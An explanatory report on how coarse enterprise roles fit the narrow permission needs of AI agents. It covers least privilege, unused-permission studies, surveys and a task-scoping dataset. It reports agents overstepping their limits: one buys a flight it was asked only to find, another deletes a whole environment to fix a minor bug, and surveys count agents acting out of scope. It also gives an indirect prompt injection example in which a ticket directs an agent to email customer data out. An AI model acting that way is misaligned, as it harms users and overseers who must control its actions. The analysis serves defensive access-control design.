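# Fitting coarse enterprise roles to the narrow permission needs of AI agents

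## Roles, permissions and what a single agent task needs

Access control determines which people and programs may read, change or send which data. A permission is the right to perform one kind of action on one kind of resource, such as reading invoices. Many companies group permissions into roles based on jobs, such as support clerk or payroll officer, and everyone in a job gets all the permissions in its role. This suits employees fairly well, because they do many different things in a week and don't want to request access for each one. It works less well for AI agents, because a company will often give an agent the same access as the person who requested the work, even though the work may be a single task that needs only two of those permissions.

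A single agent task needs a task-scoped permission set, which is a set of permissions that the agent receives for that task and loses when it ends. Two kinds of technique might produce such sets from the access records a company already keeps. Role mining computes roles from a record of which users hold which permissions, and attribute-based access control decides each request by rules. How well either can do this depends on what a role is and how an agent comes to hold one.

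### How an agent reaches company systems

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the next action. The model cannot open a database by itself, so developers give it tools. These are often wrappers around ordinary programming interfaces, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. Each tool comes with a description of what it does and what inputs it takes.

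In a typical step of the agent's work, the model reads its instructions and the tool descriptions, then writes a call, such as one to fetch a customer's support tickets. The program around the model turns the call into a request to the ticket system and attaches a credential, which is a password, key or token that shows whose authority the request is made under. The ticket system checks the credential and either returns the tickets or refuses. The result goes back to the model, which picks its next call.

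The ticket system usually receives a credential and a request, but no description of the agent's task. If the same credential also works on the mail server, the agent can send mail whether or not its task requires it. The credential's permissions therefore matter a great deal, and they usually come from one of three places.

The easiest option is to let the agent act as the user. The agent works in the user's session or with the user's password and has all the user's permissions. South calls this impersonation and objects to it mainly because it weakens accountability, since the logs show the same name whether the person or the agent acted. Another option is a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. An administrator assigns its permissions directly, and they need not match any employee's. But if several agents share the account, it must have every permission that any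 of them needs.

The remaining option is a delegated token, which the agent presents with each request. The token identifies both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it. Many such tokens follow OAuth, a standard under which an application requests named permissions, called scopes, and receives a token that includes them.

Delegation fixes the logs but does not necessarily narrow the agent's access. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* documents an "on-behalf-of" arrangement in which the agent operates with the user's permissions. Alternatively, the agent can sign in with its own credentials and permissions. The hard part is still choosing narrow scopes, or narrow permissions for the agent's own account, and someone has to do it.

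Figures for how often each route is used are rough. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals, in which 52% of organisations used application or "workload" identities for their agents, 43% used shared service accounts, and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) adds that 36% gave the agent a dedicated identity. The answers overlap because many organisations use several of these routes at once, and no category counts delegated tokens separately.

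In the same survey, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. They were giving their opinion and did not count permissions. Aembit, a company that sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

### Roles as sets and relations

Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) described role-based access control (RBAC) for commercial and civilian government organisations. These organisations were mostly thought to need discretionary control, in which whoever creates a file decides who else may use it, but Ferraiolo and Kuhn considered it inappropriate for many of them. Most later work builds on the formal version in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001). NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

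Take a set of users U, a set of roles R and a set of permissions P. The company maintains two relations:

- user-role, UA ⊆ U × R, which lists who holds which role;
- role-permission, PA ⊆ P × R, which lists what each role contains.

Both are many-to-many. A third relation, user-permission, follows from them:

UP = {(u, p) : some role r has (u, r) ∈ UA and (p, r) ∈ PA}

A user holds a permission if at least one of the user's roles contains it. Ferraiolo and colleagues do not name this relation, written UP here, but an export of a company's access lists shows it, and role mining starts from it.

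The model also has sessions, in which a user who holds several roles can activate only some of them. The permissions available in a session are the union of those in the active roles. This offers a little of what an agent needs, since someone with both a support role and a payroll role can leave payroll off. But a user can't activate only some of the permissions within a role.

Roles are appealing mostly because they reduce administrative work. Suppose 200 support clerks each need the same four permissions. Granting these directly takes 800 entries, while using a role takes 204, one for each clerk and one for each permission. When a clerk moves to another department, the administrator swaps one role for another instead of finding and revoking every old permission. NIST describes the administrator's work as determining which operations the people in a particular job must carry out, then assigning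 employees to the right roles.

Per-task grants would lose all of these benefits. If each of those clerks handles 40 tasks a day, the company must make 8,000 grants a day and as many withdrawals, for people who will need the same permissions again tomorrow. But without per-task grants, permissions can outlast their purpose. Ferraiolo and colleagues concede that, for reasons of expediency, the field had "generally ignored" the "timely revocation of trust", meaning the withdrawal of a permission once the duty that required it ends. They also define a user as a human being, noting that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents" but leaving those out for simplicity.

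### Least privilege

Least privilege, which roles only approximate, is an older principle than RBAC. It is the sixth of eight design principles for protection mechanisms in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer privileged programs to interact in unintended ways, and fewer to audit when someone suspects misuse.

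"The job" in that sentence most naturally means a piece of work, but RBAC treats it as a post in the company. For employees this mismatch was probably tolerable, partly because software was never the only restraint on them. Saltzer and Schroeder remark that "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" can do some of the protecting. A clerk whose permissions allow exporting the customer list may not know how, and would be fired for doing it. An agent has no employment contract to lose, and it receives a written description of each tool it can call, so ignorance doesn't restrain it much either.

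An agent can also misuse a spare permission without being under attack. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access-control framework for agents, describes a user who asks for a good flight and finds that the agent has bought one. A permission check would have stopped the purchase, but it could not have ensured that the agent chose a good flight. Access control limits what an agent can do but doesn't ensure that it does the right thing within those limits.

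Attribute-based access control (ABAC) evaluates rules at each request, using attributes of the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. A rule might allow an agent to read a ticket only if the agent works for the support department, the ticket belongs to the customer named in the current task, and the task is still open. A role cannot easily express the second and third conditions, so ABAC seems well suited to task-scoped access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, lists an ABAC standard called Next Generation Access Control among the candidates for agent systems. However, the rule works only if a trusted component supplies the attributes, including which task the agent is on and which customer it concerns.

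### A small company with six permissions

An invented company illustrates the mismatch. It has six permissions and four employees, and it wants agents to do four tasks: summarise a customer's tickets (T1), send an invoice reminder (T2), export payroll (T3) and answer a billing ticket (T4).

| Permission | Held by | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| a: read customer records | Ana, Ben, Dee | T1 |
| b: read invoices | Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee | T2, T4 |
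| c: read support tickets | Ana, Ben, Dee | T1, T4 |
| d: send external email | Ana, Ben, Dee | T2 |
| e: read payroll | Cal, Dee | T3 |
| f: export files | Cal, Dee | T3 |

Write G for the permissions an agent holds and N for the permissions its task needs. An over-grant is a permission in G that is missing from N; an under-grant is a permission in N that is missing from G. An agent that runs T1 with Ana's access holds four permissions and needs two, so reading invoices and sending external email are over-grants. Here is every task under the access of Ana, Cal and Dee (Ben's is the same as Ana's):

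| Task and its needs | With Ana's access | With Cal's access | With Dee's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: a, c | over: b, d | over: b, e, f; under: a, c | over: b, d, e, f |
| T2: b, d | over: a, c | over: e, f; under: d | over: a, c, e, f |
| T3: e, f | over: a, b, c, d; under: e, f | over: b | over: a, b, c, d |
| T4: b, c | over: a, d | over: e, f; under: c | over: a, d, e, f |

T1, T2 and T4 together need permissions a, b, c and d, which are exactly the ones Ana holds. For any one of those tasks, though, half of Ana's access is surplus. The surplus appears because the unit of work shrinks from a job to a task, not because the company designed the role badly, so tidying up Ana's role would not remove it.

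Permissions can be narrowed further, to a single step of a task. In T2 the agent reads the invoice before it writes the email, so it doesn't need d during the first step. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend granting tools at this level. In their example, an agent adds up a cost with a calculator and then emails the result, and it should not have access to the email tool while it is still calculating. They would also keep roles to set an outer limit, or role ceiling, on the kinds of action the agent may ever perform.

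The ceiling affects how to read the T3 row. With Ana's access, the agent lacks both permissions it needs. These gaps are under-grants by the definition, but the company wants them, because neither Ana nor an agent working for Ana should export payroll. Cal's failure at T2 is harder to judge. The agent can read the invoice but cannot send the reminder, and the table doesn't show whether the company meant to keep email from Cal or never thought about it.

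Permissions also differ in risk, which a count doesn't show. Suppose an outsider has written text in one of the T1 tickets that looks like an instruction and tells the agent to mail the customer's record to a strange address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The spare permission b does little harm here on its own, but d lets the agent send the record out. In July 2026 guidance, Microsoft warns about such combinations, in which each tool looks low-risk by itself but together they allow something that nobody approved as a whole.

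### Two meanings of "fit"

When someone says that a role fits a task, the claim may be that the role covers what the task needs, or that the role holds little else. The two come apart easily, and each has a simple measure:

- coverage = |G ∩ N| / |N|, the share of the needed permissions that the agent holds;
- tightness = |G ∩ N| / |G|, the share of the held permissions that the task needs.

Coverage and tightness are recall and precision, under names that suit permissions better. T1 with Ana's access scores 1 on coverage and 1/2 on tightness. With Dee's access, it scores 1 and 1/3. Cal's access for T3 is the best match in the table, at 1 and 2/3, but his access for T4 scores poorly, at 1/2 and 1/3. Dee's access covers every task in the company, so anyone who checks only coverage will conclude that it fits them all.

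Day-to-day operation pushes companies towards that conclusion. A missing permission stops the task and somebody complains, but an excess permission causes no visible failure. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same asymmetry in 1975 and recommended starting from no access and adding permissions explicitly, because a mistake then tends to end in a refusal, which people notice quickly.

The refusal often leads to a wider grant. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because it is quick to set up. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access, so the team grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. Coverage returns to 1, but few people check how tightness has changed.

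Both measures assume that somebody knows N. That is easy for an invented company, but for real agents, Booth and colleagues asked industry the open question of how to establish least privilege when the actions an agent will need may not be fully predictable at deployment. Their draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Even T1 can run into this problem. The agent starts with access to customer records and tickets, which should be all a summary needs, but the third ticket turns out to be a dispute about an invoice. The agent now has to look up the invoice to write a useful summary, so the task needs permission b, which was an over-grant when the agent started.

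## How much of the access that employees hold goes unused

Companies rarely have a list of what each task needs, but many of their systems log what people do. Analysts therefore usually estimate surplus access by comparing the permissions people hold with the ones they use over some period. The share used resembles the tightness measure above, but it is based on use, which is an imperfect proxy for need. It also varies greatly depending on how the analyst counts.

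### Choices behind the percentage

The measured share of access that goes unused usually depends most on the unit counted. Oso, which sells software that decides who may do what inside an application, defines two units in its *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026). "Permission usage" counts an action on a type of resource, so someone who may read 1,000 documents and reads one has used that permission fully. "Resource access" counts individual records, so staff who open 10 of the 500 opportunities in a sales database have accessed 2%.

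An invented example in an earlier version of Oso's report shows how much the share of access used depends on what is counted. All 200 people on a team can view the same 50,000 customer records. Over 90 days, 150 of them log in and together open 4,000 different records. That means 75% of the team used their permission to view records, but they opened only 8% of the records. An analyst could also count every pairing of a person with a record they can open, which gives 10 million pairs, and the share used could be as low as 0.04%.

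The measured share of unused access also depends on the time window and how inactive accounts are treated. The four employees of the invented company above together hold 17 permissions. Suppose that in the last 90 days Ana read customer records, invoices and tickets, Cal read and exported payroll, Dee only looked at invoices, and Ben was on parental leave. Earlier in the year, Ben did the same work as Ana, Cal checked invoices for the annual accounts, and Dee ran payroll while Cal was on holiday.

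| Unit, window and accounts | Used / held | Share used |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions, 90 days, all four accounts | 6 / 17 | 35% |
| Permissions, 90 days, without Ben | 6 / 13 | 46% |
| Permissions, one year, all four accounts | 12 / 17 | 71% |
| Customer records, 90 days (Ana opened 30 of 1,000) | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |

The result also depends on how the average is taken. The first row pools everyone's permissions, so Dee, who used one of six, lowers the overall share used. Averaging the four people's individual shares instead gives 40%.

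Microsoft's "permission creep index" is meant to account for the risk of unused permissions as well as their number. The company's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* describes it as a function of how many high-risk permissions an account leaves unused and how many resources the account can reach. An unused right to delete a database therefore counts for more than an unused right to view a calendar, but somebody has to decide which permissions are high-risk.

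### The 96% headline

In March 2026, Oso and Cyera, a data security company, published a joint analysis of 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion application permissions, or about 1,500 per worker. They reported that 96% of those permissions went unused over 90 days. Oso counts a permission as used after a single action, so untouched records don't inflate the figure.

The two companies explain the number differently, though. Oso says that workers used 4% of the permissions they were granted, or "less than 4%" in the earlier version. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that only 4 in 100 workers take any action in most applications, and that these workers use 17% of the permissions available to them. Oso's final report also prints both of Cyera's figures below its own 4%.

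If 4 in 100 workers were active in every application, and active and inactive workers held equally many permissions, workers would use 0.04 × 0.17, or about 0.7%, of the permissions they hold. The headline figure for unused permissions would then have to be 99.3%.

Both accounts can be true if "most applications" leaves out a few busy ones. For 17% use by active workers to amount to 4% of all permissions, the active workers must hold 0.04 / 0.17 of all permissions, or about 24%. In a company with ten applications of equal size, this would happen if 4% of workers were active in each of seven applications and 69% in each of the other three. That pattern is believable, but whoever wrote the headline may instead have turned a share of workers into a share of permissions. The share of active workers in each application would show which happened.

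Either way, workers used less than 5% of the permissions they held, and a good part of the gap comes from application accounts that nobody used for three months. A company could close many of those accounts without redesigning any roles. For agents, 17% is probably the more useful figure, because people will mostly delegate work in applications they already use. An agent that takes over a person's access to those applications receives about six permissions for every one the person used in three months.

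Workers touched 9% of the sensitive records they could reach. Oso also reports that 13% of workers could reach regulated data, such as health or financial records, and that 31% could modify or delete sensitive data. Cyera applies the 31% to regulated data, which cannot be right if only 13% of workers can reach it, so "sensitive" must be the wider category.

Oso acknowledges that the sampled companies already pay for tools to manage access and data risk, so they may not represent companies in general. Both firms also sell products for the problem they measured. In Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, chief executive Graham Neray recalls promising to shave his head if the data showed that business software was not overpermissioned.

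This is, at most, the first research on how people use permissions in business applications. Oso believes it is the first on how people use permissions in production, and Cyera states that as fact, but Microsoft had published similar figures for cloud infrastructure since 2021. That year, Microsoft found that over 90% of identities (accounts belonging to people or software) used under 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that identities used 1% of their permissions and that over 60% of identities had been inactive for 90 days. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* put the share of permissions used at 2%, across 209 million identities. The security company Permiso found 5.3% for 2022, according to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use*.

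These older numbers are mostly of historical interest. They cover platforms such as Amazon Web Services, which offer tens of thousands of permissions, and most of the identities in Microsoft's 2024 data belonged to software. They do show that very low use is an old finding.

### Profiles in Salesforce

Cyera attributes the surplus to companies managing more than 80% of access through static profiles, which are fixed bundles of permissions, much like roles. Cyera applies the figure to enterprise software in general, but it seems to come from a single product. Four months earlier, *Are Your Salesforce Permissions Protecting You* (Pearl, 2025), an article for Cyera's own research lab, had reported it for Salesforce, a widely used customer database.

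In Salesforce, every user has exactly one profile, which sets the user's basic permissions. An administrator can add any number of permission sets, which are smaller bundles of permissions for particular functions. Salesforce recommends keeping profiles minimal and granting other permissions through permission sets. Pearl found that companies mostly do the reverse, and that a quarter of users had no permission sets.

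When one salesperson needs to export a report, the administrator can create a new profile or add the permission to the existing one. Adding it to the existing profile is quicker, but gives the permission to everyone who shares that profile. Permission sets avoid this over-granting. They would also suit agents better, since an administrator could give an agent's account a minimal profile and one small set, provided the company has already divided its permissions into small sets.

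Salesforce also shows why simply counting permissions is a weak measure. A single permission, "Modify All Data", lets its holder read, change and delete every record, regardless of the rules that normally limit who sees what. Removing it from an agent's account could matter more than removing a hundred others. In most of the environments Pearl examined, about 5% of users had administrator-level access, though in a few it was around 30%.

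### Counting what people hold

The identity security company Veza (2025) reported in December that the average identity holds 96,000 entitlements, about 64 times Oso's average. Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory* gives the same figure for the average worker and a total of more than 230 billion permissions.

This is probably due more to a different unit of counting than to different companies. In May 2024 Veza itself had reported roughly 1,400 permissions per employee, and access is very unlikely to have grown nearly seventyfold in 19 months. More likely, the later count treats access to each file, table or record as a separate entitlement, so the right to read a folder of 500 files counts as 500 entitlements.

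The average also depends on how many people or accounts the total is divided by. Dividing 230 billion by 96,000 gives about 2.4 million people. But Veza also found 3.8 million dormant accounts and said these were 38% of the accounts in companies' identity systems. That implies about 10 million accounts, so the average would be about 23,000 per account.

Dormant accounts are more useful for measuring surplus access than the 96,000 figure. Veza calls an account dormant after 90 days without activity, so any study that includes such accounts will report low use, however much of their access active employees use. Veza also says that inactive users hold 16.5% of permissions, but the May 2024 release has the same figure, so it may not be a new measurement. According to that earlier release, nearly all users of Snowflake (a data platform) and of Amazon's cloud used less than 20% of the resources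 they could reach.

### What applications ask for

An agent often enters a company's systems as a registered application, which receives permissions when a user or an administrator consents. Some of the surplus may therefore come from what the application's developer requests. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) studied these requests in applications for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office suite. They found more than 8,000 applications but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069, each of which requested between 1 and 32 permissions.

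Microsoft 365 has delegated permissions, which stay within the signed-in user's access, and application permissions, which work without a signed-in user and can cover the whole organisation. It also has narrower permissions limited to one team or chat.

Longo and colleagues had no record of what the applications did once installed, so they compared each application with its peers. They grouped the applications into 24 topics based on their descriptions. Within each topic, they ran three anomaly-detection algorithms on the lists of permissions and kept only the 139 applications (13%) that all three flagged.

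To show which permissions made an application unusual, they computed a "surprise score" for each one:

S = −[x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p)] / log N

Here N is the number of applications in the topic, p is the share of them that request the permission, and x is 1 if the given application requests it and 0 otherwise. In a topic of 20 applications, a permission that only one application requests scores 1 for that application, while one that half of them request scores about 0.23.

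Some of the flagged requests are hard to defend. The project-management tool monday.com requests permission to change how every user in the organisation signs in, and Officely, a desk-booking tool, requests permission to delete chat messages across the organisation. Longo and colleagues inspected eight flagged applications by hand, and in six of them the unusual permissions looked excessive or hard to justify.

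However, the method measures how unusual a request is, which can differ from how necessary it is. It flagged Brochesia, a support tool for on-site workers, because it uses the narrow single-team permissions that few other developers use. Two notification tools requested permission to read Teams conversations, apparently without needing it, but the algorithms passed them because many similar tools request the same permission. Comparison with peers can't detect unnecessary permissions that everyone has. This applies to employees too, since 200 support clerks with the same unnecessary permission will all look normal.

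So the 13% is not an estimate of how many applications have too much access. Some of the 139 request less access than their described features need, and many of the other 930 may request more than they need.

### Surveys about agents that exceed their scope

All of these studies describe employees, ordinary software or accounts in general. The 2026 company-level evidence on agents comes mostly from surveys in which security staff report what they believe has happened.

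*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the best-known survey. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran it for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. The respondents were 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*.

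The 65% combines two answers. According to TechInformed, 29% of respondents reported a measurable impact on the organisation, and 36% reported a near miss that someone caught in time. The question asked about actions outside an agent's "intended scope or authorized access", which are different failures. The agent in the earlier example that bought a flight unasked went beyond its intended scope but stayed within its permissions, so tighter permissions would help. An agent that gets into a system it had no permission to use has bypassed a control, and preventing that requires better enforcement.

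EMA also found that 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said that new agents received just the access their task required. Another 38% gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. Only 34% checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act.

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports an earlier survey on a similar question, in which 53% of organisations said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions and only 8% said this never happened. The 445 respondents were IT and security professionals, surveyed in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

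Syskit, which sells governance tools for Microsoft 365, commissioned a survey on what companies do before they deploy AI. Poireault (2026) reports in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* that 43% of respondents had completed a thorough review of permissions before deployment, and 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access. The survey covered 327 IT and security decision-makers at US and British organisations with at least 500 employees, according to Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026). The polling company Censuswide conducted it between May and July 2026.

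Syskit reports that 90% of organisations had a confirmed or suspected security incident tied to misconfiguration or excessive access in the past two years, but only 39% had a confirmed one. The question wasn't limited to incidents involving AI. In Palo Alto Networks' *Identity Security Landscape* (2026), 96% of more than 2,900 security decision-makers said that people have access far beyond what their roles require. This figure measures opinion, and its match with Oso's 96% is a coincidence.

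The surveys also cast some doubt on an assumption behind the Oso and Cyera study, Oso's claim that most companies let agents inherit human permissions by default. None of the surveys found a majority doing so. Only 9% of Syskit's respondents let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it, and only 3% of EMA's said that agents shared or inherited credentials from user or service accounts. In the Cloud Security Alliance's other survey, described earlier, 31% let agents operate under a human identity. Part of the spread must come from wording. For example, a company that issues its agent a delegated token with all of the user's access might not call that inheritance.

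### Unused access and unneeded access

Cyera argues that companies can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing". This is probably true for accounts that nobody has opened in years, but revoking permissions that people need only rarely is riskier. A task that comes up once a year falls inside a 90-day audit window only about a quarter of the time (90/365), so the permission for it will look unnecessary in about three audits out of four. A permission for an emergency that happens every three years would look unnecessary in more than nine audits out of ten, and revoking it could leave the person on call unable to restore a failed system at night.

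Some permissions are also spread widely because the company doesn't know who will need them. In another of Oso's invented examples, 40 engineers are allowed to export project data, and only one does so in 90 days, for a presentation to the board. The other 39 didn't use the permission because nobody asked them to prepare the presentation. The company hardly needs 40 people who can export everything, but it needs at least one, and the log doesn't show which engineer will get the request next time.

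In 2021, Microsoft recommended limiting permissions to those used in the past and granting others on demand. This approach depends on granting the additional permissions quickly, as do methods that automatically trim permissions based on logs.

Using a permission doesn't prove that an employee needs it, either. An employee might look up a neighbour's customer record for personal reasons, and the log entry may look just like the ones for legitimate work.

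An employee's habits may also be a poor guide to what an agent will do with the same access. Oso and Cyera expect agents to use far more of that access than employees do, because agents work quickly and without pause. Neray cites an incident in which an engineer at Amazon's cloud division asked the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a minor bug. The agent deleted and recreated the whole environment, causing a 13-hour outage. A human engineer with the same permissions would probably not have done this.

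This shows that an agent can use a permission that a person would have left alone, but not that agents tend to use everything they hold. Oso compares a human team that opens 9% of its records in 90 days with an agent that opens 100% in seconds, but labels the comparison illustrative. In Microsoft's 2024 data, software identities used only 3% of their permissions, hardly more than the 2% for all identities, even though software works faster and for longer than people. That is some reason for caution about assuming that agents will use most of their access, but the software was mostly conventional programs that repeat fixed steps, so the comparison with LLM agents is loose.

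An agent may also need permissions that its user never uses. Suppose Ana sent no external email in those 90 days because she phones customers about late invoices. If the company trims her access to what she used, she keeps customer records, invoices and tickets. An agent working for her can then no longer email an invoice reminder (T2), while an agent that summarises tickets (T1) can still read invoices, which it doesn't need. For the tasks that remain possible, trimming removes a third or half of the surplus access, depending on the task.

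## How well agent tasks fit existing roles

Employees' logs can't show what an agent's task needs, so measuring fit directly means listing the permissions each task in a sample needs and comparing those lists with what a role contains. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, July 2026) provides data for such a comparison, using 600 office tasks at an invented company. This is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that a role can cover nearly every task and still hold about four times as many permissions as a typical task needs.

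### The tasks and their labels

TechCorp is a mid-sized software company with six departments. A written policy describes each department's tools, usual work and outside contacts. Noyan derived one role ceiling per department from this policy, so a "role" here is a whole department. All agents working for people in Finance, for example, have the same ceiling.

The dataset has 15 permissions, such as reading Slack messages, querying a database or sending email outside the company. Each corresponds to a credential a company could issue. Noyan rejected broader permissions such as "internal search" because no single credential would grant them.

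A language model wrote the tasks after reading the policy but without seeing the list of permissions. Noyan varied the tasks by mentioning production incidents, end-of-quarter rushes and sudden requests from executives in the instructions, and by asking for occasional typos. A model then read each task along with the policy and the 15 permissions, and labeled it with the fewest permissions it required. Noyan separated the two steps so that the model would not write tasks to suit the labels.

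Even so, the tasks are not independent of the roles, because both come from the same policy. A model that has just read how Finance works will mostly generate tasks that Finance is equipped to do.

One reviewer then labelled 60 randomly chosen tasks without seeing the model's answers. Only permissions inside the department's ceiling counted, which left 688 yes-or-no decisions. The reviewer and the model agreed on 97.1% of them, or all but 20. Two raters who mostly answer "no" will often agree by luck, so Noyan reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

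κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The reported κ of 0.917 implies that p_e is about 65%.

The same reviewer rechecked the 20 disagreements after seeing the model's reasons, and found their own label wrong in 10 cases, the model's wrong in 8, and 2 cases ambiguous. Correcting the labels raised κ to 0.967, but the earlier figure is more reliable because the later one depends on the reviewer checking their own work.

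Both figures show that the labels are a reasonable reading of the task descriptions. But nobody ran the tasks, and an agent running them might have needed something the descriptions don't mention.

### Tasks that needed more than the role held

In the first full run, Noyan found 46 cases in which a task needed a permission outside its department's ceiling. That is at most 7.7% of the tasks. All of them described plausible work for the department, and in most cases Noyan concluded that the ceiling was too narrow. Three changes widened the ceilings:

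- Engineering, Security, and Data and Analytics gained permission to read email, because all three regularly receive mail from outside the company.
- Data and Analytics gained permission to make web requests, because analysts fetch outside data for their reports.
- Finance gained permission to read and write in Jira, an issue tracker that its work required but the policy had not mentioned.

Two clarifications instead ruled out work the model had proposed. Under the revised policy, staff are to query the copy of Salesforce customer records in the company's data warehouse instead of opening Salesforce. When people request their personal data under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, Legal must now pass the request to Data and Analytics and may not search the database itself.

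Noyan then regenerated the tasks under the revised policy, and violations fell from 46 to 3. A September follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), reports five violations in the same dataset of 600 tasks and does not explain the difference. By either count, the ceilings cover more than 99% of the tasks.

This is weaker evidence of good coverage than it looks, because Noyan did not retest the original tasks. The model wrote new ones after reading a policy that now spelled out the approved way of working, so it was less likely to propose anything else. A stricter test would have compared some held-out tasks with the revised ceilings. The original 46 is probably the better guide to what happens when a company writes roles from its policy and then looks at what people ask for. Real requests may well differ more from policy than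 these did.

The reviewer's check of 60 tasks doesn't help here either, since it left out every permission beyond the ceiling. Noyan examined each of the 46 violations, but nobody would have noticed if the model had failed to list a needed permission beyond the ceiling.

The three expansions that widened the ceilings also gave agents in four departments extra permissions on every task, including the hundreds that never needed them. Averaged across all tasks, the expansions together add exactly one permission to a task's ceiling. They resolved at most 43 violations in 600 tasks.

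The two clarifications avoided this problem by changing how the work was done. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) argues more generally that the permissions a task needs depend on the plan the agent chooses. In its example, an agent can prepare a report by processing approved records locally, or by fetching a broader dataset and sending it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the task could be done with fewer.

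They write Π_q(g) for the set of plans that achieve goal g well enough, A(π) for the permissions that plan π requires, and G, as before, for the permissions available. The agent can do the task within its current access if

some π ∈ Π_q(g) has A(π) ⊆ G.

A ceiling violation can mean that the role is too narrow or that the agent picked the wrong plan. In the Salesforce case, the agent picked the wrong plan, since the same data was available by another route. That route isn't necessarily safer, because Noyan puts reading databases in the highest of three risk tiers.

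The GDPR case adds the option of handing part of the task to another department. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes a benchmark built around this idea. Each agent has its own department's business tools and can delegate to certain other agents. The servers reject any call without a valid token for the service being called. An agent in Legal could then complete a task that needs the database without having permission to read it.

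### How much the roles held beyond the task

The follow-up measures excess with a score that weights permissions by risk. Noyan gives a weight of 3 to each of the four highest-risk permissions, 2 to each of the eight in the middle tier, and 1 to each of the three lowest-risk ones, so an agent with all 15 scores 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31. Noyan calls the share of those 31 points that a control removes "attack surface elimination".

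Role ceilings on their own removed an average of 8.65 points, or 27.9%. Noyan calculated this on 100 of the tasks, but the department figures give the same average for all 600:

| Department | Tasks | Points left under the role | Share of 31 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 150 | 26 | 16% |
| Security | 90 | 26 | 16% |
| Data and Analytics | 90 | 22 | 29% |
| Customer Success | 120 | 21 | 32% |
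| Finance | 90 | 19 | 39% |
| Legal and Compliance | 60 | 16 | 48% |

The ceilings removed an average of 3.55 of the 15 permissions, leaving about 11.5. The reviewer's sample matches this, with 688 decisions over 60 tasks, or about 11.5 per task. The removed permissions were somewhat riskier than average, with a mean weight of 2.4 compared with 2.1 for the full list.

According to Noyan, a task typically needs only 2 to 4 permissions. The published error rates allow a closer estimate. The model missed 8.1% of the permissions that the reviewer marked as needed, and it wrongly added 1.3% of the others. If the reviewer marked m permissions as needed, the 20 disagreements give

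0.081m + 0.013(688 − m) ≈ 20,

so m is roughly 160, or about 2.7 per task. Under its role, an agent therefore holds nearly nine permissions that its task doesn't need, and tightness (the share of held permissions that the task needs) is about 23%. In Noyan's own example, an Engineering agent asked to summarise a page of the company's internal documentation needs one permission and holds 13.

The estimate of 2.7 is probably low for open-ended work, because the labels depend only on the initial request. Noyan describes an agent that starts work on a production incident with permission to read Jira, learns from the ticket that it must inspect the source code, and then must run that code to reproduce the bug. Even if such a task ends up needing six permissions, it still doesn't need about half of those in the average role.

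The 27.9% reduction is measured from an agent that holds every permission in the company, including those of other departments, so it does not mean that roles remove about a quarter of the excess in practice. Noyan argues that companies often give agents a fixed set of all the permissions their role might need, but that describes the role ceiling, which the follow-up calls the realistic baseline, and not company-wide access. A company that already limits agents to their department's access has made this 27.9% reduction and still has the other 72.1% of the points.

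Even a perfect fit would score below 100%, because a task needs some permissions. It would remove about 91% of the points if all 2.7 needed permissions were in the lowest risk tier, and about 74% if all were in the highest. The roles achieved between 31% and 38% of the possible reduction. Most of the remaining narrowing has to happen within the role. Noyan attempts this with a classifier that reads the task description.

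The measure also rises when an agent loses permissions that its task needs. An agent with no permissions would score 100%, so Noyan advises reading the figure together with the rate of under-grants. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, uses separate measures for excess and insufficient access. "Over-privilege leakage" is the share of unneeded calls that a defence allows, weighted by harm, and "sufficiency" is the share of required calls that it allows.

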